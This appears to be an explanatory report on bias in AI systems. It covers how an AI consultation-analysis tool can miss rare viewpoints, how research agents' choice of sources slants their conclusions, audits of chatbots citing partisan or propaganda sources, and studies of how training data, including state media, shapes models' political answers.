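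On these numbers, Consult agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. But the reviewers in Scotland, and the single reviewers in the benefits study, started from Consult's answer and changed it if they disagreed. Reviewers will often leave a plausible answer alone, which raises the measured agreement. In the early test, two policy advisers assigned themes themselves and a senior adviser decided which were right. Consult matched the senior adviser on 62 per cent of responses, compared with 70 to 73 per cent for the two advisers. The Department for Transport has evaluated a similar tool with reviewers who could see the AI's analysis and with reviewers who could not.

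In the benefits study, on responses from an organised campaign, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In a later round with one reviewer per response, it scored about 0.86. The incubator treats this near doubling as an improvement in performance, but it could also reflect a change in how people checked the answers.

### Why a good average can hide a missing theme

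Imagine 1,000 responses. Of these, 950 express only common themes, and Consult labels them all perfectly. The other 50 each express two common themes and a rare one, which isn't on the list. Consult finds the two common themes each time, for a score of 0.8. The average is

(950 × 1 + 50 × 0.8) / 1,000 = 0.99

Consult has lost the rare theme completely, but the average is still nearly perfect. To see the loss, the evaluators would need to calculate the share of each theme's supporters that Consult found.

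The Scottish evaluation contains enough detail to do this for one question. Consult found the theme it counted most often in 234 of the 250 responses where reviewers saw it, or 94 per cent, and the theme it counted least often in five of ten. Rarity doesn't fully explain the difference, because Consult found another small theme in 11 of 12 responses. Missing half the supporters of the rarest theme had no effect on Makinson and colleagues' other main test, which compares the themes' rankings, because that theme ranked last of ten in both Consult's count and the reviewers'.

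The evaluators defend the ranking test by arguing that policymakers care more about which themes rank highest than about exact counts. That is reasonable when a consultation is meant to find out what most people want, but less so when it is meant to find problems nobody had thought of, since a single response from a clinic or a patient can reveal one. In the benefits study, the incubator left themes with fewer than 5 per cent of responses out of the ranking test, because small changes in their counts would change their rank a lot. If a question received 5,000 responses, a view shared by as many as 249 people could be left out of the test.

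A theme missing from the list is even harder to recover. In Scotland, both Consult and the reviewers could mark a response as "Other" if it gave a reason that wasn't on the list. Reviewers used the label 793 times and Consult 47 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added "Other", they also removed Consult's label "No Reason Given". Consult had recorded these people as giving no reason when, in the reviewers' opinion, they had given one that didn't fit the list.

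Reviewers sometimes used "Other" for general negativity, or because they had overlooked a theme on the list, so not every "Other" was a lost opinion. When they looked again, they often felt that Consult's original long list had covered the response, and that they should have changed the themes less. So the model had already found many of these points, and they disappeared when the model and the officials shortened the list.

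The results of the benefits study are more favourable. Reviewers marked only 4.5 per cent of responses "None of the above", and the rate was nearly the same for people with and without a disability or health condition (4.41 and 4.39 per cent). That is good evidence that the list didn't neglect disabled people as a group. The Incubator for AI also concludes that no common theme was missing, which seems right. But 4.5 per cent of the 70,738 responses in that round is about 3,200, and the percentage doesn't show whether those responses contain one overlooked argument or hundreds of different ones.

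Reviewers could find such responses because they read every response in these samples. In May 2025 the UK government's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* announced that officials would soon use Consult on major consultations without reading every response. They would still review the themes and could search the responses on a dashboard. The government is still testing Consult on a small number of live consultations and plans a wider release in 2027. If the Scottish officials had relied on Consult's labels, they would have seen 47 responses marked "Other" instead of 793.

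## What changes when the AI finds its own sources?

When a council gives consultation responses to a summariser, the council chooses what the system reads. If it instead asks an AI to find out whether closing a road to cars harms the shops along it, the AI selects its own sources. It may find evidence that nobody sent to the council, such as a survey of bus passengers published online. But it will open only a few pages, or a few dozen, out of thousands, and that selection can slant the answer before the AI starts writing.

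### From a question to a set of documents

Basic retrieval-augmented generation often searches only once. Software called a retriever turns the question into an embedding, compares it with the embeddings of the documents in a collection, and passes the closest few documents to the model. It selects them for closeness in meaning, not balance, so a question about "damage to shops from road closures" will tend to retrieve documents that describe damage. *Mitigating Bias in RAG* (Kim, Springer and colleagues, 2025) found that a retriever's political or gender bias carried into the answers of six language models roughly in proportion, which is why some researchers try to correct the retriever instead of the model.

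A research agent searches in several rounds, and each round involves four decisions:

1. The model writes a query, based on the question and on what it has read so far.
2. The search engine ranks the results.
3. The model chooses which results to open.
4. The model decides whether to search again or start writing, unless it has reached a fixed limit.

Suppose the first page the agent opens is a traders' association survey that reports lost sales. Its next query might be "revenue loss after road closure", which brings up more reports of losses. The agent opens two of them, notices that its sources agree, and stops searching. Every citation in its report is correct, so the report would pass a grounding check. One more search might have found a study showing that sales rose after a closure.

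### How far the order of results moves a conclusion

To measure this effect, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, gave agents a fixed collection to search. For each question there is a candidate pool of N documents, and each document has a score Y between −1 (it points fully against a claim) and 1 (it points fully towards it). They compare two averages:

- Candidate-pool average = (Y₁ + Y₂ + … + Y_N) / N
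- Opened Mean = the average score of the documents the agent read

Suppose an agent searches a pool of ten documents on the claim that road closures harm shops. Four fully support the claim (+1 each) and six fully oppose it (−1 each), so the candidate-pool average is (4 − 6) / 10 = −0.2, slightly against the claim. The agent reads four documents. If the search engine lists the supporting ones first, the agent might read three of those and one opposing document, so the average of what it read, the Opened Mean, would be +0.5. If the opposing ones come first, it might read the reverse, for an Opened Mean of −0.5. The two reports would probably disagree, even though the pool is the same. Xiao and colleagues call the difference between the two Opened Means ranking sensitivity, which is 1 here.

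In the main experiment, the pools came from medical reviews and covered 200 questions with 3,169 studies, or about 16 per question. Two open-weight models, Qwen2.5-32B and OLMo3-7B, searched for four rounds per question. Changing which side came first moved the Opened Mean by an average of 0.24 on a scale two points wide.

The shift was much larger for arguments than for medical studies. On PERSPECTRUM, a collection of evidence for and against debatable claims, it averaged 1.07 in searches of up to five rounds. With up to ten rounds it was still 0.96, even though that figure comes from a calculation that tends to give smaller numbers. The scoring probably explains part of the difference, because a PERSPECTRUM document usually counts as fully for or fully against a claim, while a medical study that finds no significant effect scores close to zero.

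Real search engines don't sort their results by side, so these figures measure how easily an agent can be misled, and the slant in everyday use may be smaller. The experiment is closer to everyday use when one side publishes far more than the other or works harder to rank highly.

Xiao and colleagues also tested Open Deep Research, an agent whose code is public. They replaced its web search with the PERSPECTRUM documents but left its planning, query writing and report writing unchanged. The agent investigated 36 claims three times under each ranking, which gave 108 pairs of searches. Both searches in a pair started from the same query, but by the fourth round 64 per cent of the pairs had different queries and 75 per cent had opened a different sequence of documents. The researchers had set the model to always give the same output for the same input, so the queries could differ only because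 of what the agent had read. This is direct evidence that early documents influence later searches. It doesn't show that the new queries were more one-sided, since a query's wording can change without changing its slant.

After the agent's first two selections, the Opened Mean was off by 0.57 on average. In 49 per cent of the searches, it put the evidence in the wrong category (for, against or neutral).

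In a separate experiment with 4,800 searches, Xiao and colleagues compared the effects of the agent's choice of documents and its decision about when to stop. In some runs they chose the documents at random, and in others they fixed the search at ten rounds. When they ran the same question three times, the effect of document choice was fairly consistent, at about 0.68 on a scale where 1 is perfect repeatability, while the effect of stopping was much less consistent, at about 0.10. Repeating a search may therefore average out some of the random variation in when an agent stops, but it is less likely to remove a skew in which documents the agent opens.

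### Correcting for what the agent didn't read

Pollsters who reach too many pensioners give each pensioner's answer less weight. Xiao and colleagues' correction, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), applies similar reasoning to documents. Before the search, a simple model predicts the score of every document in the pool from features visible in advance. The agent then searches, and the actual scores of the documents it reads show how far off those predictions were. In outline:

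estimate = m̄ + λ × (1/K) × Σₜ (Yₜ − mₜ) / (N × pₜ × sₜ)

Here m̄ is the average prediction for the whole pool, Yₜ and mₜ are the actual and predicted scores of the document read in round t, and K is the maximum number of rounds. The weights depend on pₜ, the probability that the agent would pick that document, and sₜ, the probability that the search would reach round t. In a pool of ten, a prominent document with a 40 per cent chance of selection gets a weight of 1 / (10 × 0.4), or 0.25, while an obscure one with a 5 per cent chance gets a weight of 2. The factor λ, between 0 and 1, limits how much a few documents can change the estimate.

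| | Public agent, Opened Mean | Public agent, CESS | Medical questions, Opened Mean | Medical questions, CESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 0.57 | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.16 |
| Ranking sensitivity | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

On the public agent, CESS cut the average error by 60 per cent and ranking sensitivity by 87 per cent. The share of searches in the wrong category fell from 49 to 31 per cent.

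The advance predictions seem to account for most of the gain in accuracy on the public agent. The predictions alone, made before the agent had read anything, missed the candidate-pool average by 0.24, only slightly more than the full correction did. In the ten-round test, a cruder method that pulls the Opened Mean towards the typical result for other questions had a smaller error than CESS (0.24 against 0.31), though it depended more on the ranking. The evidence that the weighting helps is stronger on the medical questions, where the predictions alone were off by 0.26 and CESS by 0.16.

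Applying CESS to a commercial research agent requires a list of every document the agent could have read and the probability of each choice, and nobody has such a list for the open web. If the agent can't reach part of the pool, the method gives a range instead of a single figure. With half the pool out of reach, the range covers half the scale. The candidate-pool average also gives a press release the same weight as a clinical trial unless somebody sets other weights in advance, so it describes the pool and may be a poor guide to the truth.

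The corrected figure also cannot be used to measure how much a particular search distorted the evidence. Corrected figures from two searches of the same pool should agree by design, even if the agent read very different documents in each. Xiao and colleagues had to change the search and run it again to measure the distortion.

### One-sided answers to debate questions

Commercial research agents don't show the pool of sources they choose from, but auditors can check their reports for balance. *DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these agents on 168 debate questions from ProCon, a website that sets out both sides of public controversies. GPT-5 split each answer into statements and labelled each statement as for, against or neutral towards the position implied by the question. An answer counts as one-sided unless it contains at least one statement for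 and at least one against.

| Product | One-sided answers | Statements per answer | Relevant statements that no listed source supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 54.7% | 142 | 12.5% |
| You.com deep research | 63.1% | 53 | 74.6% |
| Perplexity deep research | 63.1% | 30 | 97.5% |
| GPT-5 with ordinary web search | 69.7% | 35 | 58.9% |
| Gemini deep research | 80.1% | 24 | 53.6% |
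| Copilot Think Deeper | 94.8% | 37 | 90.2% |

The definition can be lenient, since a single opposing statement among 142 is enough to pass. Long answers have more chances to include one, which may have helped GPT-5's deep research. The definition can also be harsh, since an answer made up entirely of neutral statements counts as one-sided.

The wording of the questions matters too. One question was "Why can alternative energy effectively not replace fossil fuels?" A literal answer would list reasons on only one side. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues consider that a failure, and they report that GPT-5's deep research gave one-sided answers to both versions of the same debate, agreeing with the question's premise each time. Two people with opposite assumptions could each get a long, cited report that confirmed what they already thought.

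Good citations don't guarantee balance, and the clearest example is the best-sourced product in the audit, GPT-5's deep research. It cited every source it listed, and those sources supported seven in eight of its relevant statements, but more than half of its answers were one-sided. The audit can't show whether the search or the writing caused this. The agent may have opened only sources on one side, or it may have read both sides and reported one.

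These percentages describe the products as they were on 27 August 2025. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, May 2026) reports a newer study by Forum AI, which put more than 3,100 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. On elections, 90 per cent of the answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources. Only about 36 per cent contained a factual error, so bias and sourcing probably account for many of the failures. The 90 per cent figure combines all three faults, so it doesn't update DeepTRACE's rates of one-sidedness.

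One obvious remedy is to have the agent research a topic from several standpoints. *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Yijia Shao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called STORM that does this. STORM looks for different perspectives on a topic and simulates conversations in which writers with those perspectives question an expert, whose answers come from web searches. It then turns the results into an outline and an article. Experienced Wikipedia editors found its articles better organised and broader than those of a simpler system, but they also found that bias in the web sources carried over into the text. A wider range of questions can bring in pages that a single line of inquiry would miss, but those pages still reflect their writers' perspectives and purposes.

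### What five models read about the Senate races

The US midterm elections of November 2026 let researchers study how models search for information about events that are still unfolding. Models finish training months before polling day, so they have to look up the latest polls and often the candidates. *Inside AI's election news diet* (Miyazaki and Thompson, 2026) asked five models the same open-ended question about each of the 35 Senate races every day for 18 days. The study collected more than 15,750 answers, or about five per model for each race and day, and recorded what the models searched for and which sources they cited.

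The models began by searching for different things. Claude searched for polls in 30 per cent of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6 per cent. GPT and Gemini rarely searched for polls and focused on the candidates' positions, while Grok looked up candidates, issues and voting procedures.

The models also cited different sources. About a quarter of GPT's citations went to government websites, mostly state election offices, and almost a fifth to the candidates' own campaign sites. More than half of Claude's went to news. Claude also often cited Wikipedia and polls, but almost never a campaign or government site. The news outlet cited most was AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the *New York Times* for Grok. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that averages polls.

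Most pairs of models shared less than 10 per cent of their sources when they answered the same question on the same day, so a voter's choice of chatbot largely determined whose reporting the answer relied on. The answers didn't necessarily disagree, because two outlets can report the same facts. GPT's use of campaign sites also shows why counting source types can't show whether an answer is fair, since a campaign site is the best evidence of what a candidate promises but a poor guide to whether the promise is realistic.

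### Partisan sites that look like local newspapers

Readers can tell who is behind a campaign site more easily than who is behind a "pink slime" site, which a political group runs in the style of an independent local newspaper. Analysts at NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, asked seven chatbots about candidates and issues that six left-leaning and six right-leaning pink slime sites had covered. They published the results in Politico Magazine in September 2026. According to the extracts in Slashdot's *Are AI Chatbots Spreading Misinformation to US Voters?* (2026), 48.2 per cent of the 168 answers cited at least one of these sites. In 7.7 per cent, such sites were the only sources cited in the answer itself, although the list at the end included others.

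The rates ranged from 70.8 per cent for ChatGPT to 29.2 per cent for Grok. Each rate is based on only 24 answers, because the 168 answers were split among seven chatbots. ChatGPT cited a pink slime site in 17 of its answers and Grok in seven. A gap that wide is probably real, but Claude, at 50 per cent, was only one answer below Copilot and Perplexity, at 54.2 per cent. The overall rate also doesn't estimate how often an ordinary voter would encounter these sites, because NewsGuard built its questions around topics the sites had covered.

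Only one of the 81 or so answers that cited a pink slime site mentioned that a source was partisan. The other 80 or so passed on a political group's material as if it were local reporting. NewsGuard compares the one disclosure with all 168 answers, but this smaller group is the fairer comparison because the remaining answers had nothing to disclose. In Alaska, for example, American Independent Media was behind *The Alaska Independent*, and the Republican-aligned group One Nation was behind *The Alaska Navigator*, according to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026). Novaknown also points out that NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a browser extension that labels news sources inside chatbots.

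The chatbots cited left-leaning sites three times as often as right-leaning ones. The analysts think this may have more to do with how much the progressive sites published than with any bias in the models. If so, even a politically neutral search would have returned more left-leaning sources.

A month later, Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, described an even narrower operation. The NPR reporter asked ChatGPT which House candidates in Michigan's 4th district cared about affordability. ChatGPT listed the Democrat Sean McCann first, as having the "Most detailed published affordability plan", and linked to the *Kalamazoo Beacon*, which had published 16 stories, all about McCann. The *Beacon* was one of ten sites that each promoted a single Democrat in a competitive House race, and Huo could not establish who ran them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT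 Cited Sites Posing as Local News, NPR Finds* (2026) reports that ChatGPT cited the network in 19 answers, about half of the total in NPR's test.

ChatGPT's statement about McCann may have been true. If one candidate has a website explaining his plan and his opponents don't, his plan will be the most detailed one a search can find. A fact-checker who compared the statement with its source would not object, even though the ranking reflects who paid for a website as well as who cares about affordability. Google's products avoided promoting these sites, according to Huo, so a search system can apparently keep them out.

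### Foreign falsehoods, a more encouraging test

Chatbots were much better at resisting source material when it was false. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an experiment with NewsGuard on 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or actors aligned with them had spread since December 2025. For each story, the researchers wrote one neutral question and one that assumed the story was true. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots with web access in July 2026 and entered them into four search engines.

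An answer counted as a debunk only if it was accurate from the start, analysed the claim or its sources correctly, and reached the right conclusion. The chatbots did this about three-quarters of the time. All six rejected the premise when asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

The chatbots also left false stories completely unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The scoring favoured the search engines, because a page of results passed if at least one relevant link did not repeat the falsehood, whether or not a user would have clicked on it.

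AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both. As a group, they debunked most of the stories, but they left falsehoods unchallenged more often than the ordinary links did. Google's usually debunked the story, Microsoft Bing's usually didn't, and DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half of the questions, so its result is based on a small number of answers. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links, and that people rarely ask such questions.

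Some failed chatbot answers included the right information but put it too far down. Meta AI repeated a false claim that a French magazine had reported thousands of Ukrainian soldiers staying in France illegally. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR classed such answers as muddled rather than as debunks.

These results look better than those from 2025, but the 2025 and 2026 tests used different questions and chatbots, so they don't establish a trend. NewsGuard (2025) found that ten chatbots repeated false claims 35 per cent of the time, up from 18 per cent a year before. By then the chatbots had stopped declining to answer and had begun to search the web. Searching improved some answers, but *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (Axios, 2025) reported that it also led the chatbots to draw on unreliable outlets.

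The propaganda test and the midterm audits required models to detect different problems. A false story about a bombed monastery can be checked, and NewsGuard had written fact-checks of all 15 stories. The *Kalamazoo Beacon* selects facts that favour one candidate, and no fact-check shows what it leaves out. A search may also find few other pages about a House candidate's plans.

The supply of good sources also mattered for answers about false stories. Claude's unsuccessful answers cited state-aligned sites more often than its successful ones did. In a working paper described by NPR, Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found that AI tools are less accurate when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Wack and other researchers have also found that fact-checks in a model's training data may greatly improve its answers, so what looks like good searching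 may partly reflect what the model had already learned.

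## Whose perspectives do language models learn from their training data?

A chatbot that debunks a false story may be relying on fact-checks in its training data. What a model learned in training matters even more when no document settles the question, such as whether a town should put drivers or pedestrians first. People wrote most of the training data, and some groups contributed far more than others. Researchers have compared models' answers with the views of real populations, and a few have changed the training data to see the effect.

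### Erasure and stereotypes

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes representational harms as negative or skewed portrayals of social groups, including stereotypes, cultural misrepresentation and erasure. Such a portrayal is harmful even if nobody loses a job or a loan because of it. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) separates erasure from stereotyping. For example, a model erases wheelchair users if it describes the users of a road without mentioning them, and stereotypes them if it mentions them only as people who need help.

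*Reflections and New Directions* cites causes besides hateful text: framing, the scarcity of text from some cultures, and the filters that developers use to select good-quality text. These filters can favour what outsiders wrote about a group over what its members wrote about themselves.

Researchers who study "bias" often don't specify which harm they mean or whom it affects, a criticism that *Personas Are Not People* (2026) takes from earlier work by Blodgett and colleagues. Opinion polls allow a more specific test because they record how members of named groups answered the same question.

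### Comparing models with polls

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) gave nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. For each question, they recorded the probability that the model assigned to each option, rather than a single answer. They could then compare the model's distribution of answers with that of all respondents, or of 60 groups such as Democrats or people over 65.

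Their measure of agreement, which they call alignment, is

alignment = average over all questions of [1 − W / (N − 1)]

N is the number of options, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest total shift in answers along the scale needed to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose a question has four options from "a great deal" to "not at all", and every respondent chooses "a great deal". A model that puts all its probability on the neighbouring option is one step away and scores 0.67, while a model that puts it all on "not at all" is three steps away and scores 0.

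All 60 groups matched the US population better than any of the nine models did. Most of the models were about as far from the population as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change. The most informative comparison is between two OpenAI models, davinci, which had learned only from internet text, and text-davinci-003, which had also been trained on human feedback. In this training, people judge a model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the ones they prefer.

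| Group | Davinci | Text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

Davinci was closest to moderates and people on low incomes, while text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals and people on high incomes. But text-davinci-003 matched every group in the table less well than davinci did. Its score for liberals was lower than davinci's score for the very conservative, so it is a liberal model mainly in the sense that it matched liberals better than other political groups.

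The poor match comes largely from overconfidence. On most questions, text-davinci-003 put more than 99 per cent of its probability on one option, whereas members of any real group disagree with each other. For example, it put more than 99 per cent on approval of Joe Biden, which Santurkar and colleagues compare to a caricature of liberal opinion.

The people who gave the feedback may explain some of the shift. OpenAI had reported that the workers for an earlier model were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65. People over 65 were also among the groups that all nine models represented poorly. Santurkar and colleagues stop short of a firm conclusion because OpenAI hasn't published who rated its commercial models.

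Telling models to answer as a member of a group brought most models' answers only slightly closer to that group's. The shift was similar for all groups, so models still matched some groups better than others. The group a model matched best also varied by topic. Text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals overall but to conservatives on religion.

These findings all concern American opinion, questions in English and models that are now several generations old. Santurkar and colleagues also leave open whether the opinions models favor in multiple-choice answers also appear in the free text people ask them to write.

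### Changing the data to change the model

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, tested directly whether a model's lean can come from its training data, which a poll comparison can't show. They continued training copies of two small early models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text: left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning material from news outlets, and the same three categories from the discussion site Reddit. They had filtered out text that looked hateful, so the collections contained ordinary partisan writing.

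The researchers measured the result with the political compass test, a questionnaire of 62 statements that gives a social and an economic score between −10 and 10. The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. The largest shift was in RoBERTa's social score, which went from 2.97 to −3.03, on the liberal side, after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most shifts were much smaller, and longer training on more partisan text didn't push RoBERTa to the extremes.

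Feng and colleagues then trained the RoBERTa copies to detect hate speech and misinformation. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but the copies made different mistakes. Both copies trained on right-leaning text classified a false claim by Donald Trump about record crime as true, while both trained on left-leaning text classified it as false. The reverse happened with a false claim by Bernie Sanders about water prices in Flint, Michigan. The average differences were small. On hate speech against Black people, for example, the copy trained on left-leaning news scored 89.9 and the one trained on right-leaning Reddit posts scored 88.0.

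The copies differed only in their extra training text, so the study is good causal evidence that partisan text can change both a model's stated opinions and its performance on other tasks. The political compass test is a weaker part of the study. Critics object to its vague statements and unclear scoring, and Feng and colleagues accept that it centres on Western debates. Researchers still use the test, and Brookings applied it to recent chatbots, including some that their makers present as conservative.

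Later work broadly confirmed that models differ from the populations they serve. *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence* (Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel, 2025) found that ChatGPT's values differ from those of the average American. Danish researchers had chatbots take positions on statements from the questionnaires that parliamentary candidates answer. They concluded that chatbots are biased and that people shouldn't use them for political advice (University of Copenhagen, *Researchers*, 2026).

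### One opinion for a whole group

More recent studies focus less on which side a model favours and more on how much variety it loses. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025) reviews attempts to get a wider range of views by giving the model an identity or asking in another language. These methods produce different answers, but often ones that capture only a group's average view or what outsiders believe about the group.

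*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) had five models answer as people from various demographic groups, and two of the five gave answers further from the real groups' opinions than a random baseline.

*Alignment by Stereotyping* (2026) explains how a model's answers can seem to improve while losing the differences between individuals. The study gave seven models, including GPT-5.1, demographic profiles of the people they were meant to represent. For five of the seven, the profiles brought the answers closer to the group's average, but did so by moving individual answers towards a prototype of the group. For example, if half of a town's cyclists love a plan and half hate it, a model that answers "no strong view" for every cyclist would match the average exactly without matching any cyclist's opinion.

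Replacing the profile with a record of the person's earlier conversation partly restored the variety. In a check on 80 real conversations, this worked for three of four models. A person's own words therefore seem to be better material than a list of their characteristics. The council with no letters from bus passengers has another reason to distrust a model's paragraph about what passengers think, because it would probably describe a typical passenger whom few real ones resemble.

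### State media in the training data

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, May 2026) provides the strongest causal evidence on how training data shapes a model's political answers. It reports six studies, five on China and one across 37 countries. The researchers argue that governments which control their media also fill the web with favourable text, and developers then train on it, without either side planning the result.

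In the first study, Waight and colleagues searched CulturaX, a public training collection built from web crawls, for wording from 530,694 newspaper articles that followed Chinese government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches official ideology. They counted a web document as a match if it shared enough five-word sequences with one of these articles. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 per cent of the Chinese-language collection and roughly 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from about 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matches came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would still take in most of the matching documents.

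Companies don't publish their training data, so the second study tested whether commercial models had memorised wording from state-coordinated media. Waight and colleagues picked 20-word phrases typical of that media and gave five OpenAI and Anthropic models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of the Chinese web. The text was therefore probably in their training data, but this doesn't show that it affected the opinions they express.

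In the third study, Waight and colleagues further trained copies of Llama 2, an open-weight model with very little Chinese in its original training data, on one of three collections: scripted news, unscripted news from state-controlled media on similar topics, or ordinary Chinese web text. They then gave all the copies the same training in following instructions. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answer to a question about China was more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80 per cent of the time. The other two collections also made the answers more favourable, but by less. After 64,000 documents, the scripted-news copy's answer described China as "a democratic country", while the web-text copy's answer still described it as autocratic.

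The comparison between the three collections shows that Chinese text does not all make a model warmer towards China to the same degree. The size of the effect is harder to generalize to commercial models, because Llama 2 was trained on the scripted news last, and text from late in training tends to influence a model more. In a commercial model's training data, the same articles would be mixed with trillions of other words.

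In the training experiment, the effect was strongest when the questions were in Chinese. If commercial models had been trained on the same material, they should also answer more favourably in Chinese than in English. The fourth study tested this prediction. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers to the same question, one originally in Chinese and one in English, with both translated into one language to hide which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time on questions about China and 52.8 per cent of the time, close to chance, on other questions. When AI models judged the answers about China, they rated the Chinese one more favourable 68.8 per cent of the time for Claude Sonnet, 72.6 for GPT-3.5, 84.0 for GPT-4o and 88.2 for Claude Opus.

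The fifth study repeated the test with questions from real users that mentioned Xi Jinping or the Chinese Communist Party, and found the same pattern. It also recorded what Chinese-speaking users asked ChatGPT for on political subjects. Half of the requests were for new text such as school essays, 30 per cent were for information or opinions, and about 18 per cent were for help with existing text, including summaries.

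Only the language of the question changed in these two audits, so the language caused the difference in the answers. The audits can't show that state media is the reason, because people may write more warmly about their own country in any language, without instructions from a government.

The sixth study addresses that objection by comparing 37 countries. Waight and colleagues chose countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language, so that text in the language mostly comes from one media system. In countries with less press freedom, models' answers were more favourable to the government in the national language than in English. In countries with a free press, the difference was close to zero or slightly reversed. This result is correlational. Countries with little press freedom also differ in wealth and in how much people write online, and either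 could affect a model's answers. The pattern still held when the researchers used Spanish or Chinese instead of English as the comparison language, and when they used other measures of press freedom.

Only the third study shows that state-scripted text causes favourable answers, and it used a small model. The others show that the text is present in training data, that commercial models have probably learned from it, and that their answers differ in the way the explanation predicts. Waight and colleagues accept that each result could have an innocent explanation, but argue that only their account fits all six.

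### The same test on newer models

The models in those audits date from 2023 and 2024, so the team repeated the second, fourth and sixth studies on newer ones. *Cross-National Audit*, part of the project's website, lists GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among them. Every model still gave more favourable answers about China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Across countries, answers in the national language tended to be more favourable where the press was less free, with a correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship).

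The new models also completed far more of the state-media phrases. Part of the increase may come from changes in method, because *Memorization Evidence* describes new instructions and a higher limit on the length of completions. The cross-country check also differs from the original because it leaves out every question that a model refused to answer in either language, which removed a third of the questions for DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 2.5 per cent for GPT-5.5.

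A small gap between languages can be misleading. DeepSeek V4 Pro was so favourable to China in both languages that comparing them reveals little. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares nine models with each other in the same language, and DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. A company could also close the gap by translating every question into English before the model answers, but the underlying influence would remain.

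### What developers add after pretraining

DeepSeek's answers probably reflect more than Chinese web text. The company operates under Chinese regulation and chooses how to train its models after pretraining. In the original research, DeepSeek's R1 gave a more pro-China answer than GPT-4o to 99 per cent of the questions. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell how much of this difference comes from the web, from the company's later training or from instructions to the finished model.

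The models called OLMo 2 allow a closer look because their developer publishes the training data. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) classified samples from four stages of training as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral:

| Stage | Left-leaning documents | Right-leaning documents | Left for each right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 12,790 of 299,915 | 4,644 | 2.8 |
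| Late pretraining | 10,537 of 200,000 | 3,374 | 3.1 |
| Instruction tuning | 2,863 of 193,447 | 242 | 11.8 |
| Training on preferred answers | 5,792 of 313,609 | 920 | 6.3 |

More than nine in ten documents were neutral at every stage of training. Among the rest, left-leaning documents always outnumbered right-leaning ones, by the widest margin in instruction tuning. But this ratio alone can't predict the finished model's lean, because instruction tuning contained the smallest share of political text, and the many neutral examples may teach a model to avoid taking sides.

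Developers can also change a model's politics after this training, deliberately or by accident. Waight and colleagues note that xAI has acknowledged that a change to the software behind Grok's responses steered the chatbot towards one political topic. The information scientist Ceren Budak also draws attention to companies' decisions in her comments on a newer *Washington Post* test, quoted in *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026).

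### Political lean in open-ended answers

The *Washington Post* published that test in June 2026. It looked at the arguments chatbots gave on controversial political questions and whether they came from the left, the right or both. The Decoder reports these results:

| Model | Answers with only left-leaning positions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
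| Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Gemini gave both sides in the other 93 per cent of its answers. Arya's result is surprising because the chatbot belongs to Gab, a right-wing social network. Gab's politics evidently didn't remove whatever lean the model had already learned. Grok took an exclusively right-leaning position on trans rights, in line with the public views of Elon Musk, who owns Grok's maker, xAI. The Decoder suspects that somebody intervened on that topic.

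The rounded percentages are consistent with a test of 30 questions. If there were 30, Claude and Grok differ by one answer, which is too small a difference to rank them, while GPT-5.5 and Gemini differ by 22. A different choice of controversies could have changed all the figures. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

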